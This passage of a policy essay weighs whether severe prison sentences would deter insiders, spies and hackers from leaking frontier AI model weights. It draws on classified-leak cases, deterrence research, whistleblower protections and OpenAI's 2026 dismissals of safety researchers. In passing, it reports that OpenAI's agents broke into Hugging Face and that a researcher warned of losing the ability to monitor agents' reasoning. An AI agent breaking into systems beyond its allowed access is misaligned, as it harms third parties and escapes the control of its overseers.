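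Watching people also prevents some crimes better than others. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, according to Nagin. Taking weights is more like fraud than robbery, since the insider misuses access she already has, out of public view. But a developer can watch its own computers much more closely than the police can watch a city, and can also refuse a suspicious request. Nagin thinks police prevent crime mostly by discouraging people from trying, and a rule that two employees must approve every copy of the weights could work the same way.

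### Five kinds of leaker

An insider who wants to sell weights is the most likely to compare the reward with the penalty. A longer prison sentence might deter her if she plans to stay in the country, but it would hardly matter if she plans to leave before anyone notices the theft. An alarm that goes off while she is copying the file could lead to her arrest before she leaves. Requiring a second person's approval would force her to find an accomplice, who might report her.

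Someone who leaks weights out of conviction may expect to go to prison and do it anyway. A longer sentence could deter an undecided person, but it could also persuade a determined one to flee first or publish anonymously. Limits on access stop a leaker whatever her motive. If she thinks the company is hiding a danger, a way to report it to someone she trusts might remove her reason for leaking.

An employee who leaks model weights through carelessness doesn't consider the penalty beforehand, because he doesn't realise that he is about to leak anything. The threat of punishment could make him more careful in general, but software that blocks uploads of very large files to outside servers would be far more reliable.

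A longer American prison sentence would do almost nothing to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never leaves his own country. The difficulty of breaking in could deter him, as could the chance that the developer will discover the operation and expose his other methods. If he recruits an insider, though, that person can still be prosecuted.

Whether severe penalties deter criminal hackers depends largely on where the hackers live. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers with breaking into Yahoo. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. Police there arrested him, and an American court later sentenced him to five years in prison. None of the other three appears to have stood trial in the United States, so doubling the sentence would have made no difference to them.

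Developers can also make leaks easier to trace. Przybylski and colleagues report that people are less likely to reoffend when they know the authorities already have their DNA. A watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model might similarly discourage an employee, but not a spy whose government would keep the copy private.

### Leaks of classified information

Severe sentences for leaking government secrets have existed for decades, and people have leaked anyway.

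| Leaker | What they disclosed | Main charges | Outcome | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, army intelligence analyst | About 700,000 military and diplomatic documents, in 2010 | Espionage Act offences and theft | 35 years, which President Obama cut to about seven | To start a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency (NSA) contractor | Files on mass surveillance, in 2013 | Two espionage offences and theft | No trial; went to Russia | To expose the surveillance |
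| Joshua Schulte, CIA programmer | CIA hacking tools, published in 2017 | Espionage and hacking | 40 years, partly for possessing child abuse images | Anger at the CIA, according to prosecutors |
| Jack Teixeira, member of the Air National Guard | Documents on Ukraine and other subjects, in 2022 and 2023 | Six Espionage Act offences | 15 years | To inform and impress friends online |

Newspapers published Snowden's first documents on 5 June 2013, two days after the start of Manning's court-martial, in which Manning faced a possible life sentence. The risk of a long sentence may have influenced Snowden's decision to leave for Hong Kong before publication, but it did not prevent the leak. Teixeira, who was 20 or 21, shared secrets with online friends nearly a decade after Manning received 35 years. He doesn't seem to have expected the documents to spread.

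Better security might have stopped several of these leaks. The Air Force disciplined 15 people after finding that Teixeira's superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job but had not done enough about it. After Snowden's leak, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for system administrators. An internal CIA review of the theft of its hacking tools found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that nothing effectively stopped them from copying files to portable drives. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks published the material. The review concluded that if the thief had secretly given the tools to a foreign government instead, the CIA might still not have known.

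American indictments of foreign state hackers show that the severity of a penalty matters little without an arrest. In 2018 prosecutors charged 12 Russian military officers over interference in the 2016 election. None of them appears to have stood trial, and the same is true of the five Chinese officers in the 2014 case and the four in the Equifax case. The charges do make it risky for them to travel to countries that cooperate with the United States, and companies can learn from the charges which methods the hackers use.

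Occasionally a foreign intelligence officer travels and is arrested. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to recruit people to get jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024, after about six and a half years in custody.

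These cases do not show how many leaks the law has prevented. The public would see one leak if ten people considered leaking and the threat of prison stopped nine, or if only one person considered it and nothing stopped him. Around four million Americans have security clearances, and very few have disclosed secrets on this scale. Fear of prison may be one reason, but so may loyalty, careful vetting, or a lack of interest in the documents. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar groups of people who have access to the same secrets but face different penalties, and no such comparison seems to exist. The record also omits spies who were never caught.

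### The best case for severe penalties

Even if longer sentences deter few people, they may still be just. Nagin concludes that lengthy sentences can be justified only as retribution, meaning that the offender deserves them. Someone who knowingly gives a criminal gang a model that can attack hospitals has arguably done something much worse than an engineer who takes a design to a competitor, and setting the same maximum sentence for both does not reflect that difference.

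A longer sentence can also make an insider demand more money. Suppose an engineer would want $1 million for every year in prison and sees a 10 percent chance of serving the full sentence. She would ask for at least $1 million if the sentence were ten years and at least $2 million if it were 20. The extra million might be too much for a small criminal group, but it would matter little to a government that could otherwise spend hundreds of millions developing a similar model. If she saw a 50 percent chance of serving the full sentence, she would want at least $5 million even for ten years, and the government would also have to worry that she would tell investigators who had paid her.

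Severe penalties help prosecutors negotiate guilty pleas. Teixeira faced up to 60 years and received 15 after pleading guilty, and his plea spared the government a trial involving classified documents. A plea agreement in a case about weights could require the thief to reveal where every copy had gone. That information would be most useful while only one buyer had the file, because officials might still recover it or at least warn likely targets.

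The argument that harsher penalties would make extradition easier is weaker. Treaties generally require the act to be a crime in both countries with a possible sentence of at least a year, and existing trade-secret law already allows longer sentences than that. Many treaties also exclude political offences, which can include espionage, so a foreign judge may be more willing to extradite someone for theft than for spying. Making the theft of weights a crime in both countries would help more than lengthening the sentence in one.

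Prison also keeps an offender from committing another crime. But an employer would probably never again give a convicted weight thief access to a frontier model's weights, so a longer sentence adds little protection. The thief might still pass on knowledge of training methods, though that knowledge becomes less useful every year. Locking up a recruiter for a spy agency doesn't stop the agency from sending someone else. Przybylski and colleagues call this the replacement effect and find it in drug dealing and organised theft.

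### Punishing a harm that nobody can undo

A public leak cannot be undone, which gives people another reason to want severe penalties. In the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, the punishment should rise with both the harm and the chance of escaping punishment. If a leak does $1 billion of harm and the authorities catch one leaker in ten, the penalty would need to be equivalent to $10 billion for leakers to pay, on average, for all the harm they do. No engineer can pay that, so the state would have to rely on prison.

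Punishment comes after a leak and can't recall the copies. A single public leak also makes the model available to everyone. In an invented example, five people decide at different times to leak a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If a harsher law persuades one of the five to give up, the chance falls to 59 percent. If better controls instead halve each person's chance of success, it falls to 41 percent. The example illustrates why deterring only some leakers gives limited protection, though harsher laws and better controls could be combined.

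Arnold (2025) makes a similar argument about espionage in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He regards prosecutions such as Ding's as reactive because the government catches spies only after they have got in. For the most dangerous models, he recommends government-audited data centres, staff vetting and continuous security training. He would also treat the models as state secrets, which could bring them under the severe penalties of the Espionage Act.

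Somebody has to check that such controls work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how seven other security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power and health care, enforce their rules. The American Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found that some had not even used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators rarely imposed harsh punishments and mostly used the threat of them to get companies to fix problems.

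Punishments can even make a theft worse if they don't rise with the harm. An engineer who has copied the weights but not yet shared them can still change her mind. If copying carries the maximum sentence, she risks no extra punishment by selling or publishing the file. Economists call the need to graduate punishments marginal deterrence, and *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crino, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) found support for the theory in the sentences of American prisoners. The theory suggests keeping the heaviest sentences for people who sell or publish weights, and giving a much lighter one to someone who returns the only stolen copy.

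### Silence about mistakes

If employees fear prison, they may hide accidents. Suppose an engineer discovers that he has left the weights on a server open to the internet. If he tells the security team at once, they can close the server and check whether anybody downloaded the file. If he thinks reporting the mistake could send him to prison, he may close the server himself and say nothing, and the company may never learn whether anyone has a copy.

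Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator usually won't fine them or suspend their licences. The protection doesn't cover crimes. Congress could similarly limit any new crime to knowingly disclosing weights, and protect employees who promptly report an accident. Because people don't plan honest mistakes, this would weaken deterrence only slightly.

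### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Severe penalties could also silence people who want to report real dangers. Current protections are narrow. Federal trade-secret law protects only confidential reports of suspected crimes, but a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Neither law clearly protects an employee who takes the same concern to an outside safety researcher or a journalist.

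OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from legitimate cooperation. OpenAI suspected the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages on the app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company had begun looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats.

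The researchers deny breaking any rules. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also deny being the source of the article. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside group that investigated how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

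OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October to a letter published by the three safety researchers the company had fired. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and they described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it would keep working with outside assessors.

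Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who disclose its secrets, and a disclosure can be harmful even when the employee means well. But ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI acted fairly, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed.

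In an earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Nothing in the public accounts of either dispute suggests that anyone took weights. If a new law made it a serious crime to disclose any sensitive information about AI, people in a similar dispute might risk prison as well as their jobs. A law limited to weights would threaten whistleblowers much less, because they can describe a danger or let an official test the model without giving anyone the weights.

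### Recruitment and foreign-born staff

AI companies recruit worldwide, and some researchers might avoid a job in which a misunderstanding could lead to a long prison sentence. Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring security clearances could also shut out many foreign-born researchers. Screening can flag innocent people and may miss employees who are merely careless or short of money. A more limited background check could cover foreigners, but the government would need new legal powers and procedures to carry it out.

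The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how a campaign against theft can go wrong. The department started it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. It later brought many cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, often without alleging that they had stolen anything. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted, though some cases were still pending.

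Police arrested one of the accused, MIT professor Gang Chen, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no evidence of bias but acknowledged that the programme had created a harmful perception of it.

In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, some 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. But Qian's figures suggest that most leading AI researchers of Chinese origin stayed.

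Those who stay may be less willing to talk to the authorities. If a foreign official asks a Chinese-born engineer for help, she is one of the few people who could warn her employer before a theft. But if she expects that reporting the request would put her under investigation, she may turn the official down and tell nobody, and he can then approach one of her colleagues.
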